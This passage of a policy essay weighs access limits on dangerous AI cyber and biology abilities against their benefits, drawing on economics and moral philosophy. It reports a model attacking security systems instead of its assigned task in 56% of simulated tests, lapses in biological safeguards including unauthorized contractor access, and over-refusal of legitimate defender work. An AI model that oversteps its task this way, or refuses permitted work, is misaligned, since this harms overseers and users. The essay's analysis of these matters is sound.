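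Many defenders have run into high refusal rates on leading models from several companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks with no obvious connection to security, especially long ones. A limit on hacking can therefore also hinder ordinary programmers, and an estimate that covers only security teams will miss this.

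### Defenders left out

Vetting tends to favour organisations that are already well protected. A bank can describe its security team on an application form and pay for the computing. Justicz spent about $5,000 of his own money finding several flaws, an amount few volunteer maintainers could afford.

OpenAI has tried to correct this with $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers have priority. The company wants them to use the credits within six months. That may be too fast for a water utility with one IT employee, who has to learn the tool, check its findings and repair old equipment without cutting off the supply. OpenAI is running a pilot that combines access with training, which should help more than credits alone.

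The subsidy starts in the United States, with partner countries to follow. Elsewhere, OpenAI has given access to NATO, the EU's cyber agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. Nobody seems to have measured what defenders in poorer countries lose by waiting. The loss could be large, because attackers can reach a hospital in any country. A hospital whose government has no access is exposed to any misuse that occurs despite the restrictions, but gains little of the protection.

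### Exemptions for biologists

Anthropic also restricts access by user in biology. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining classifiers against biological weapons, with access controls that exempt trusted users from the classifiers. The policy's list of safeguards doesn't specify what a biologist has to show to qualify. Vetting biologists may be easier than vetting hobbyists who look for software flaws, because employers could vouch for their researchers and many virologists already work under a safety committee's supervision.

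But a single mistake could be far worse. In the earlier vaccine example, a limit on dangerous abilities means losing a benefit of 500 averted deaths a year. Suppose exempting 10,000 biologists restores all of that benefit, and the danger is an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people. The exemption is worth having only if it raises the yearly chance of such a pandemic by less than one in 20,000. That averages one in 200 million per biologist, which is too low for any background check to confirm.

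This doesn't rule out exemptions. The relevant risk is the chance of harm that AI adds, and an expert virologist may need its help less than anyone. But the calculation favours exempting fewer people, for particular projects, over exempting anyone with a biology degree.

### Measured leakage

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not been running on one part of its traffic for eleven months, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The traffic came from people Anthropic hires through outside vendors to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody was reviewing the conversations. The vendors vetted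 these workers, and many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model search for harmful biology in everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few of the conversations they reviewed could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

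That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a model having caught the conversations that mattered. The result is also stronger evidence about the contractors than about the safeguard. If one person in 100,000 would misuse such access, a group of 50,000 will probably contain none, and the result will be the same whether the safeguard works or is switched off. A criminal group that learned of the gap would be more likely to misuse it than a random sample of people.

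Anthropic did not consider these contractor platforms in its February risk assessment, and it says in its new report that the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. An estimate of harm under restricted access should therefore allow for routes that nobody has listed. In a separate incident, a few contractors gained unauthorized access, which for about two weeks included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned about the route only through an outside tip, then closed it within a day.

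### Permanent withholding

A developer can also withhold a model from everyone outside the company. At level 4, this makes sense only if the restricted version still exceeds a fixed ceiling or if its leaks are much worse than expected.

Withholding only one function gives up fewer benefits. In May, even defenders in OpenAI's top access tier couldn't get help with stealing credentials or writing malware, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). But these limits can change quickly. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests, and by August OpenAI had trained a successor that completed 95% of the advanced requests in its test.

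A withheld model can still do harm from inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and no malicious customer was involved. OpenAI later built simulated tests in which a model could attack security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but neither vetting customers nor withholding the model addresses this risk.

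### Head starts and open models

Most restrictions on access are temporary in effect, because somebody else eventually releases an equal model. If a rival offers that model with similar safeguards, the restriction can survive. It can't survive the publication of an equal model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since anyone can then run it on their own machines, where no developer can vet users, monitor them or take the model back. Until then, defenders have a head start:

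head start = time until an equal open model appears − time the developer takes to give defenders access

A test by the company Vals, in which models carried out multi-step attacks on simulated corporate networks, suggests that the first term is short. In November, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks and a Daybreak model completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

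t3n's *Hacking-Skills* (2026) identifies the Daybreak model as GPT-6 Sol and calls it OpenAI's most capable known model. That seems doubtful. OpenAI lets Blue users have GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, but reserves the same treatment of Astra for Red, along with GPT-6 Cyber. Open models are probably further behind those two than eight points.

The gap in scores also doesn't measure how many months open models lag behind restricted ones, but a rough estimate is possible. A source told Axios in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber was about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected defenders in April. GPT-6 Sol is newer and presumably better. If an open model nearly matched GPT-6 Sol in November, it may well have caught up with the restricted models of the spring, which would make the lag about seven months or less. This estimate is an inference from two simulated tests, and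 the lag could be longer on real networks.

A seven-month head start is long enough for a software company that can repair its own product in a few weeks, but too short for the average hospital, which takes 471 days to install a patch, and for fixing most of the open-source flaws in the Glasswing ledger. OpenAI calls the head start a narrowing "defender's window".

A temporary restriction can still be worth having. At level 4, seven months of restricted access would avoid about 187 deaths and forgo benefits equivalent to saving about 20 lives. Any further gain depends on what defenders repair in the meantime. If they repaired nothing, harm would rise to 400 deaths a year as soon as attackers switched to an open model. Fixing enough flaws to cut those attacks by a quarter would save 100 of those lives each year.

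From then on, the original developer's restriction prevents almost no harm. It may also block few benefits, because defenders who are refused can switch to the open model, as Hugging Face did during its own break-in. Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, thinks the open model's low price already gives defenders a strong reason to switch. The developer could then relax its safeguards on the older model and keep the strict ones for its newest, much as OpenAI's tiers do now. That is sensible for one company, but the harm from the older capability may still be several times what society had agreed to tolerate.

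## Weighing economic gains against rare catastrophes

In the level 4 example, the economic gains counted as equal to preventing 100 deaths a year. A regulator needs an exchange rate between money and lives to calculate a number like that. Governments already use one for decisions about things like road safety, but it is much less clear that the same rate applies to an AI capability that might kill millions of people.

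### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled to one expected death. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and real incomes, currently sets the official figure at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. At the current figure, the economic gains at level 4 would be worth $1.42 billion a year.

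This rate describes small risks that people run separately, and it becomes hard to interpret when the risk to each person is large. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses a rounder value of $10 million and considers a 1% risk of death. Avoiding that risk would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than the US economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000). People might be able to pay that over a decade or two. But for a 50% risk, the same calculation gives $5 million, which hardly anybody has.

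The rate also has a problem when each person's risk is small but a single event would kill many people at once. Suppose a disaster that would kill 10 million of the world's 8 billion people has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. Each person's chance of dying in it is about 1 in 8 million a year, and at the official US rate, avoiding that risk is worth less than $2 per person. The arithmetic is correct, but someone deciding what to pay for a safer car is thinking about a death in a world that otherwise carries on as normal. We can't infer from that decision what they would pay to avoid living through a year in which 10 million people die together.

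### The maritime ratio

Koessler and colleagues describe a different method that maritime regulators have tried. The regulators use aviation to set how much benefit an activity must bring to outweigh one death, because aviation has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They measure the benefits of flying by company revenues, then apply the resulting ratio to ships.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that airlines earn $1 trillion a year and 500 people a year die in accidents. The ratio is $2 billion per death, so an AI company that earns $40 billion a year would be allowed to cause 20 expected deaths a year. This is about 140 times stricter than using the value of a statistical life, because the ratio reflects how safe flying has become, not what people would pay to make it safer. If airlines halved their accident deaths, the AI company's allowance would fall to 10 deaths, although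 nothing about AI had changed.

Revenue may miss scientific advances, as Koessler and colleagues warn. A company that gives its model away would also get no allowance, even if thousands of hospitals used it. Another company could raise its allowance by selling more subscriptions to a chatbot that writes wedding speeches, even though writing speeches has nothing to do with the dangerous ability.

### How much one limit would cost the economy

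AI's total economic benefit could be huge, but economists disagree about how soon it will arrive. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics and computers didn't change that rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI may well raise growth, but that "weak links", tasks that hold up everything else, will slow the increase. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but their productivity has grown far less because someone still has to decide what to compute.

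Jones's calculations give a sense of scale. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even unlimited free software would have only a limited effect on total output. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which accounts for about half of what goes into production, GDP would rise by 19%, according to the Conversable Economist post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article. Jones stresses that the calculation is purely illustrative and that changes of this size would take decades.

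Even a 19% gain in US output, which is about $29 trillion a year, would be worth about $5.5 trillion a year, equivalent at the official rate to preventing nearly 390,000 deaths annually. A developer who could count that whole gain against the harm from misuse would pass almost any test of net benefit. But a limit on a single dangerous ability would not deprive the economy of all its AI.

A limit on writing exploits could plausibly affect no more of the economy than software. If making software free is worth roughly software's 2% share of the economy, the whole gain is about $580 billion a year. Losing 1% of that gain would cost $5.8 billion, the equivalent of about 410 deaths, and losing 0.1% would be equivalent to about 41. The tolerance in the earlier example was 100 deaths, so the decision could depend on a percentage that nobody seems to have measured. A developer could measure it with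 the same kind of trial as for vaccine researchers, but comparing how much software customers finish. The trial would also capture losses from faulty filters, which could be larger than the losses from limiting exploits.

Conversable Economist suggests that better health may end up mattering more than output. Counting health gains would avoid having to convert output into lives, since the benefits would already be measured in lives, but a different problem would remain.

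### A thousand lives a year against a small chance of disaster

Suppose an AI capability saves 1,000 lives every year but adds a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10 million. As with the engineered pandemic in the vaccine example, the expected deaths come to 1,000 a year, the same as the number of lives saved. A regulator who goes by expected values should have no preference between permitting the capability and forbidding it.

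Over ten years, there is a 99.9% chance that the ability saves 10,000 people and the disaster does not happen. Even over a century, the chance of a disaster is only about 1%. An official who permits the ability will almost certainly retire with an excellent record, but so would one who permitted an ability ten times as dangerous. A regulator therefore can't learn much about this kind of risk by waiting to see what happens.

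One reason to refuse the bargain is that a disaster does damage beyond the deaths. When COVID-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, reduced economic activity cost the country nearly 4% of GDP, according to Jones. In today's economy that would be about $1.2 trillion, equivalent to some 82,000 deaths at the official rate, so the economic loss adds only about 6% to the human toll. That estimate leaves out lost schooling, lasting illness and political damage, and a deadlier disease could also kill or frighten away the people who keep hospitals and power stations running. Jones also points out that damage to one part of a system can be very costly when the system is only as strong as its weakest part, and gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system.

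Deaths from scattered causes also have side effects, which a fair comparison would include. But if side effects grow faster than the number of deaths, as seems likely for a disaster of this size, counting them makes the capability's expected harms outweigh its benefits. A regulator can still use expected values by including these side effects in them.

Another reason for caution is that a regulator may not be able to reverse a decision to release an ability. Suppose experts think the yearly chance of disaster is either zero or 1 in 5,000, with equal probability, and that two years of laboratory trials would show which is right. On average the chance is 1 in 10,000, as before. Waiting two years loses no lives in expectation, because the ability would be expected to take as many lives as it saves. After the trials, the regulator can release the ability if it is safe and withhold it if it isn't,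 for an expected gain of 500 lives a year.

If the developer can withdraw the ability later, the regulator could get the same gain as waiting by allowing its release now and requiring its withdrawal if the trials go badly. Waiting is only better when nobody can undo the release, as with downloadable weights. Waiting also has to produce information, which a pause alone won't do. Even if the true chance of a disaster were 1 in 5,000 a year, two years would pass without one 99.96% of the time, so two years without a disaster would reveal little about the risk.

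Diminishing returns to consumption matter when AI makes people much richer, but they are a weaker reason in this example because the thousandth life saved is worth as much as the first. Even if the benefit were $14.2 billion of income instead of 1,000 lives, that is less than $2 per person worldwide, too little for anyone to start running out of useful things to buy.

### Stricter limits for larger disasters

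Some regulators build extra caution about large accidents into their limits. In the Dutch nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, the limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, divided by N squared:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest acceptable chance per year | Expected deaths per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
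| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

The Dutch rule requires an accident that kills 1,000 people to be 10,000 times less likely than one that kills 10, whereas a regulator who cared only about expected deaths would require it to be 100 times less likely.

Extending the formula to 10 million deaths gives a limit of 1 in 100 quadrillion a year. The disaster in the example is 10 trillion times more likely than that. The rule wasn't written for such disasters. Nobody could show that an AI model meets it, so applying it would amount to a ban.

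If the rule describes how bad accidents are, and not only how often they may happen, it implies that one accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as 10,000 accidents that kill 10 each, which together kill 100,000. It is hard to explain to the families of those 100,000 why each of their losses counts for a hundredth as much. Damage beyond the deaths can justify some extra caution about large accidents, but probably not a hundredfold difference per death when an accident kills 1,000.

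Even a much milder rule than the Dutch one would make the expected harm in the example exceed the benefit. The Dutch rule weights a disaster by the number of deaths raised to the power of 2. With a power of 1.1, a disaster that kills 10 million counts as about 50 million separate deaths, so the expected harm is equivalent to around 5,000 deaths a year, against 1,000 lives saved. There is no consensus on how much caution is right. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries.

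### Growth against extinction

Diminishing returns become central when the benefits are large enough to change how people live. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. His answer depends heavily on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much once consumption has doubled.

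In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. Jones made up the 1%. Society decides how many years to run the AI, and should continue as long as

growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

The left side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the US at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so the right side starts at about 6 and the AI is worth running. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to another purchase, so the right side rises until it reaches 10. With γ at 1, this takes 40 years, and by then consumption is 55 times higher and the total chance of extinction has reached 33%. With γ at 2, it takes 4.5 years, and consumption grows by 57%.

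His second model has a single gamble. Society can raise growth from 2% to 10% a year forever, but everyone might die at the start. Jones also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite immediately, and one that halves the death rate so that people live 200 years on average, up from 100. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case:

| γ | First model, 10% growth | Single gamble, 10% growth | Single gamble, infinite consumption | Single gamble, 10% growth and half the death rate |
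|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for the single gamble) | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds so little when γ is 2 because satisfaction has a ceiling. With Jones's numbers, the average American already has six-sevenths of the most satisfaction that consumption could provide, so extra wealth can add at most the remaining seventh, while extinction would take away everything. When γ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values above 1.

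The results are also sensitive to the size of the risk, and nobody can currently tell a 1% annual risk of this kind from a 2% one. If the AI in the first model adds a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, the left side of the condition falls to 5, and under all three values of γ it is best never to run the AI.

Longer lives change the answer because they don't lose value the way extra purchases do. Dying of cancer and dying in an AI disaster are the same loss to an individual, so a large cut in ordinary deaths can offset a large risk of disaster. Giving more weight to the future strengthens this effect because many future people would also live longer. In one version with infinite consumption, longer lives and less discounting of the future, Jones finds that a 91% risk of extinction would be acceptable at γ of 2 or 3.

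That number is a reason to be cautious about the model. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Someone who could have the cures ten years later at a tenth of the risk would have little reason to accept the full risk now.

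The more serious problem for judging a capability limit is that Jones weighs the risk against the whole acceleration in growth. Suppose limiting one ability would remove a hundredth of the extra growth, so that the economy grows by 9.92% a year instead of 10%. With γ at 2 and no change in the death rate, his formula then justifies accepting an extinction risk of only about 1 in 6,000 to avoid the limit, compared with 4.9% for the whole acceleration. The acceptable risk falls by a factor of 300, not 100, because each addition to growth is worth less than the one before. A developer who cites Jones's larger percentages to defend one dangerous ability is therefore crediting that ability with nearly all the growth AI might bring.

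In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much society should spend to reduce the risk. If the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1% and spending could eliminate up to half of it, the optimal amount in his model is 15.8% of GDP each year, even with no weight given to future generations. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, but in about a third of them the optimal amount is zero, usually because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. The output lost to a capability limit is a form of such spending. It may achieve a lot if the limit works, but very little if attackers can download an equally capable model.

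### When nobody knows the odds

Every calculation so far depends on knowing the probability of disaster. Suppose instead that the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 a year. The middle guess is the same as before, but the average is about 1 in 2,700, because the high guess raises it far more than the low one lowers it. Expected deaths from the disaster that kills 10 million people therefore rise from 1,000 a year to 3,700.

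The economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning much further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008). People with limited evidence about a process don't know how widely its outcomes can vary. They can learn from new observations, but they can't rule out more extreme outcomes than any they have seen. Allowing for this uncertainty gives the distribution of outcomes a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly as they get worse.

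Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines fat tails with strong aversion to losing nearly everything. For example, in a series of ever worse disasters, each half as likely as the one before but twice as bad, every disaster adds the same amount to the expected loss. If the series never ends, the total is infinite, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify giving up almost anything for a slight reduction in the risk. When γ is above 1, extra consumption can add only a limited amount of satisfaction, but satisfaction falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Jones's caution about growth comes from the first property of this kind of function, and Weitzman's infinite loss comes from the second.

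The climate economist William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. He accepts that where it does hold, standard tools such as cost-benefit analysis can't be used. The economist Robert Pindyck (2011) argued that it makes little sense to assume the pain of losing consumption grows without limit. If that pain is limited, the expected loss is finite even when the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman (2011) answered his critics that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to his particular formulation.

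Nordhaus and Pindyck make the stronger case on whether expected losses can be infinite, at least for disasters measured in deaths. A disaster can't kill more people than are alive, so the expected number of deaths is finite. If each death has a finite value, the total loss is finite too. But Weitzman's basic idea still holds. When there is little evidence, the worst outcomes can account for most of the expected loss, and a regulator who uses only the most likely estimate will set the limit too loosely. A regulator could reasonably use the average of several experts' probabilities instead of the median, and require stronger evidence before accepting that a disaster is too unlikely to count.

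Society also faces more than one possible catastrophe, and Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that judging each one separately can lead to bad decisions. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a society consumes 100 units a year and faces five threats. Preventing each would cost 25 units and, considered alone, is worth 30. Each project passes a cost-benefit test, but all five together would cost 125 units, more than the society has. Even after paying for only some of them, people would be so much poorer that giving up another 25 units would be a far greater sacrifice than giving up the first 25. The society therefore has to choose which catastrophes to avert, and the value of averting one depends on which others it averts.

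A limit on exploits or virus design would cost far less than a quarter of the economy, so their result hardly affects it. The result matters more for proposals to halt AI, which would compete with spending to prevent pandemics or nuclear war. Other threats can slightly reduce the value of preventing an AI disaster, because some of the people saved would die in a different disaster. Jones thinks this makes little difference as long as the other risks are small.

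### The case for taking the risk

Some costs of caution are easy to underestimate because they accumulate. If a limit cut growth from 2% a year to 1.9%, people would barely notice at first, but their income would be about 5% lower after 50 years than without the limit, and about 9% lower after a century. A single limit might reduce output once without slowing growth, but it could slow growth permanently if it took away an ability that researchers need to make discoveries.

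This argument is stronger when the economy has weak links, meaning tasks that hold back total output. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, and even infinite output of some tasks leaves the total finite. If AI takes over most research but a limit leaves virology to unaided humans, virology may become the task that delays new medicines. The limit would do little harm at first and much more once other research had sped up. This is a good reason to review limits regularly and to exempt vetted researchers. Regulators probably have time to do so, since the same model suggests that explosive growth may be 75 years away, according to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance.

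Delay can also lead to far more deaths than in the earlier example. If AI halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, as in Jones's scenario, about 1.7 million fewer Americans would die each year. Each day of delay would therefore mean more than 4,600 additional deaths. No existing AI comes close to such an effect, and most of the research could continue under a limit on dangerous abilities. Still, anyone who proposes a long pause because of a 1-in-10,000 risk should estimate how many days it would delay medical progress.

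The strongest argument for taking the risk is that the same ability may prevent other catastrophes. Suppose a natural pandemic that kills 10 million people has a 2% chance of happening each year, and the ability lowers that chance to 1.98%. It then prevents two such disasters for every one it causes. Irreversibility, damage beyond the deaths and extra caution about large accidents all become reasons to permit the ability. Fat tails don't decide the question, because the worst natural pandemics are also poorly understood. If the expected loss were infinite with or without the ability, the dismal theorem would give no guidance.

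Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell make a broader version of this argument, which Jones summarises. They suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to endanger itself but not yet rich enough to spend what safety requires. If so, speeding up growth may be best, because it would get us through the dangerous period sooner. This is a reasonable argument against slowing the whole economy, but a weaker one for releasing a particular dangerous ability, which may add a lot of danger and very little growth. The pandemic argument has a similar weakness. If vetted scientists with restricted access can achieve the whole reduction from 2% to 1.98%, giving the public the same ability adds to the risk of an attack without making natural pandemics any less likely.

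## Objections to trading lives for gains

At the official US value of a statistical life, $14.2 million in economic gains offsets one expected death, even if a million people gain only $14.20 each. Many philosophers think no number of such small gains could make up for a death. Others object that the people who die never agreed to the risk, that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, or that lives and money have no common measure. These objections are strongest when a regulator weighs deaths against profits or convenience, and weaker when the benefit is saving other people's lives.

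### Small gains to many people

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on a worker in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to stop broadcasting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks the station should free the man at once, however many people are watching.

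Scanlon's reason comes from contractualism, the theory that an action is right if one could justify it to each person it affects. A viewer can complain about missing 15 minutes of football, and the worker can complain about an hour of agony. Scanlon compares these complaints one person at a time, and the worker's is far stronger. He doesn't add up the viewers' complaints, because nobody experiences the total. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis making the same point that when two people in a room have toothache, one can say the room contains twice the pain, but nobody in it feels that much.

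On this view, a model that saves ten million programmers an hour of work each does not make up for one patient who dies when ransomware shuts down a hospital.

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough mild headaches could outweigh a death. He reasons that some large number of mutilations would be worse than one death, and that some larger number of slightly less serious injuries would be worse than those mutilations. The comparisons continue through broken ankles and sprained ankles to headaches. If each group of injuries is worse than the one before, the headaches are worse than the death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step fails. If a single death is worse than any number of mutilations, for example, then it would be better for everyone in the universe to be mutilated than for one person to die.

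In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. One possible gap is that its chain of injuries, each slightly milder than the last, must reach headaches in a finite number of steps. If the differences keep shrinking, the chain may never get there.

Norcross's other argument, which is harder to answer, concerns speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives every year, and drivers would mainly lose convenience. Yet most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. Those who do think so face the same question about 40 miles per hour, then 30. Norcross considers eight differences that might make it obviously wrong to kill someone to cure headaches but acceptable to leave the speed limit where it is. He rejects them all, including the fact that nobody can identify the victims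 of a higher limit. Carlson calls the analogy dubious.

Even if the analogy fails in some respects, most people accept some deaths for convenience when they choose traffic rules. This counts against an absolute ban on such trades, but it doesn't show that the official US rate is the right one for an AI that can write exploits. Scanlon himself later said he had been "under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation" (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*).

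### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

The worker in the transmitter room is already in pain, but a regulator who sets a capability limit doesn't know who will be hurt. Contractualists disagree about whether people's complaints against such a policy should depend on their prospects beforehand ("ex ante") or on what happens to them afterwards ("ex post").

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for judging by prospects. In his main example, as Rüger describes it, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. There are three to choose from:

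| Vaccine | What happens to the children |
|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, but each is left with one paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 survive unharmed, and 1,000 whom doctors can already identify die |

Someone who judges by outcomes will choose vaccine 1. With vaccine 2, at least one child will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg.

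Frick prefers vaccine 2. A guardian who cared about only one of the children would choose it for her. If a healthy life scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 2 gives her an expected score of 9.99 and vaccine 1 gives her 8. The same is true of every other child, so whoever chooses vaccine 2 can tell each of them that the choice was in her interest. Nobody could say this to the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 would certainly fail. Rüger notes that Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but has since changed his position, crediting Frick.

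For a population-wide risk of misuse, the two approaches can give opposite answers. In the earlier example, a capability adds a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people. If everyone is equally at risk, avoiding that risk is worth less than $2 a year to each person at the official US rate. By Frick's reasoning, the developer could therefore justify the release to everyone by giving each person a benefit worth $2 a year, even though the theory starts from the premise that small gains should not be added up.

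Judging by outcomes avoids this result but can be far too strict. Zameska describes a version that counts a possible harm in full, however unlikely it is. This version would forbid the capability no matter how large the economic gain, along with most roads and many medicines. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many of the principles contractualists have proposed amount to adding up harms under another name. She argues that the rest would "rule out all action" if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

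Rüger thinks that people who judge by outcomes can take probabilities into account. But they would also need to consider how many people might die. A capability that causes 400 scattered deaths a year is almost certain to kill someone, while the disaster has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in any year. A rule based only on the chance of at least one death would therefore rank the scattered deaths as a much bigger problem, even though the disaster causes 1,000 expected deaths a year.

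Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses small risks to argue again that headaches can outweigh a death. He first claims that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. He then claims that it is better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day. It follows that one death is better than five million such headaches. Contractualists who judge by outcomes can reject the second claim and prefer the headaches, because the risk is over 99% likely to kill somebody. Those who judge by prospects can instead reject the first claim, on the grounds that one person's certain death is worse than a tiny risk to each of five million.

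Rüger's own objection to Frick concerns what the chooser knows. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he fires at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the heavy boxes, which will splinter and permanently disfigure the other 25. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 25-in-26 chance of being in a heavy box. If an unharmed life scores 10, a disfigured life 9.5 and death 0, firing at the ordinary box gives each hostage an expected score of 9.62, compared with 9.52 for firing at the heavy boxes. By Frick's reasoning, you should now let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

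A regulator could face something similar with hospitals. Suppose AI halves the yearly chance of a serious break-in, from 1% to 0.5%, at 90 hospitals but triples it to 3% at ten that can't install patches. If nobody knows which ten these are, the average risk falls to 0.75%, and release is in every patient's interest as far as anyone can tell. Once a survey identifies the ten, their patients have a stronger complaint than anyone else. A regulator who judged only by patients' prospects could therefore avoid the complaint by not commissioning the survey.

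Frick partly answers this with the case of a vaccine that will fail some children whom doctors could identify only with a very expensive test. He thinks the doctors may vaccinate without testing because there are justifiable limits on what they must spend. But asking hospitals whether they run equipment that no manufacturer patches would cost little compared with the harm at stake, so not knowing which ones do would be a poor excuse.

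*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging by prospects also cannot explain why a society owes the victims compensation afterwards. If the gamble was in a patient's interest when the regulator took it, she seems to have no complaint after she loses. Most people would think society still owed her something, and a regulator who relied on Frick's argument would need a separate reason to compensate her.

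### Consent and a share of the benefits

Professional risk analysts usually measure a risk by its expected harm, as *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains. This measure leaves out who runs the risk, whether they agreed to it, and whether they benefit from it. A patient who agrees to an X-ray accepts a small risk for her own benefit, but people don't usually get such a choice about the release of an AI model.

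Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Enforcing this right without exceptions would make it impossible to drive or to heat a house with a wood stove. Hansson therefore allows it to be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. It isn't enough that the benefits to society as a whole exceed the risks. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each also gets to drive.

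Norcross's discussion of speed limits suggests how hard it is to meet a requirement of consent. Children who die on the roads had no vote and no choice about travelling. Car exhaust kills people who never go near a car. Many adults who choose to drive have no other way to reach a doctor or a food shop. If consent were essential, existing traffic rules would fail too. Hansson's condition is easier to meet because people can benefit from a system they never agreed to, but someone who dies of pollution from other people's cars may not have benefited much either.

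Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, offers a practical method, which sorts people by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or make the decision. For the flaw-finding model, the result might be:

| Group | Exposed to break-ins? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Somewhat | Yes, through sales | Yes |
| A bank with a security team | Yes | Yes, through patches | Only whether to use the model |
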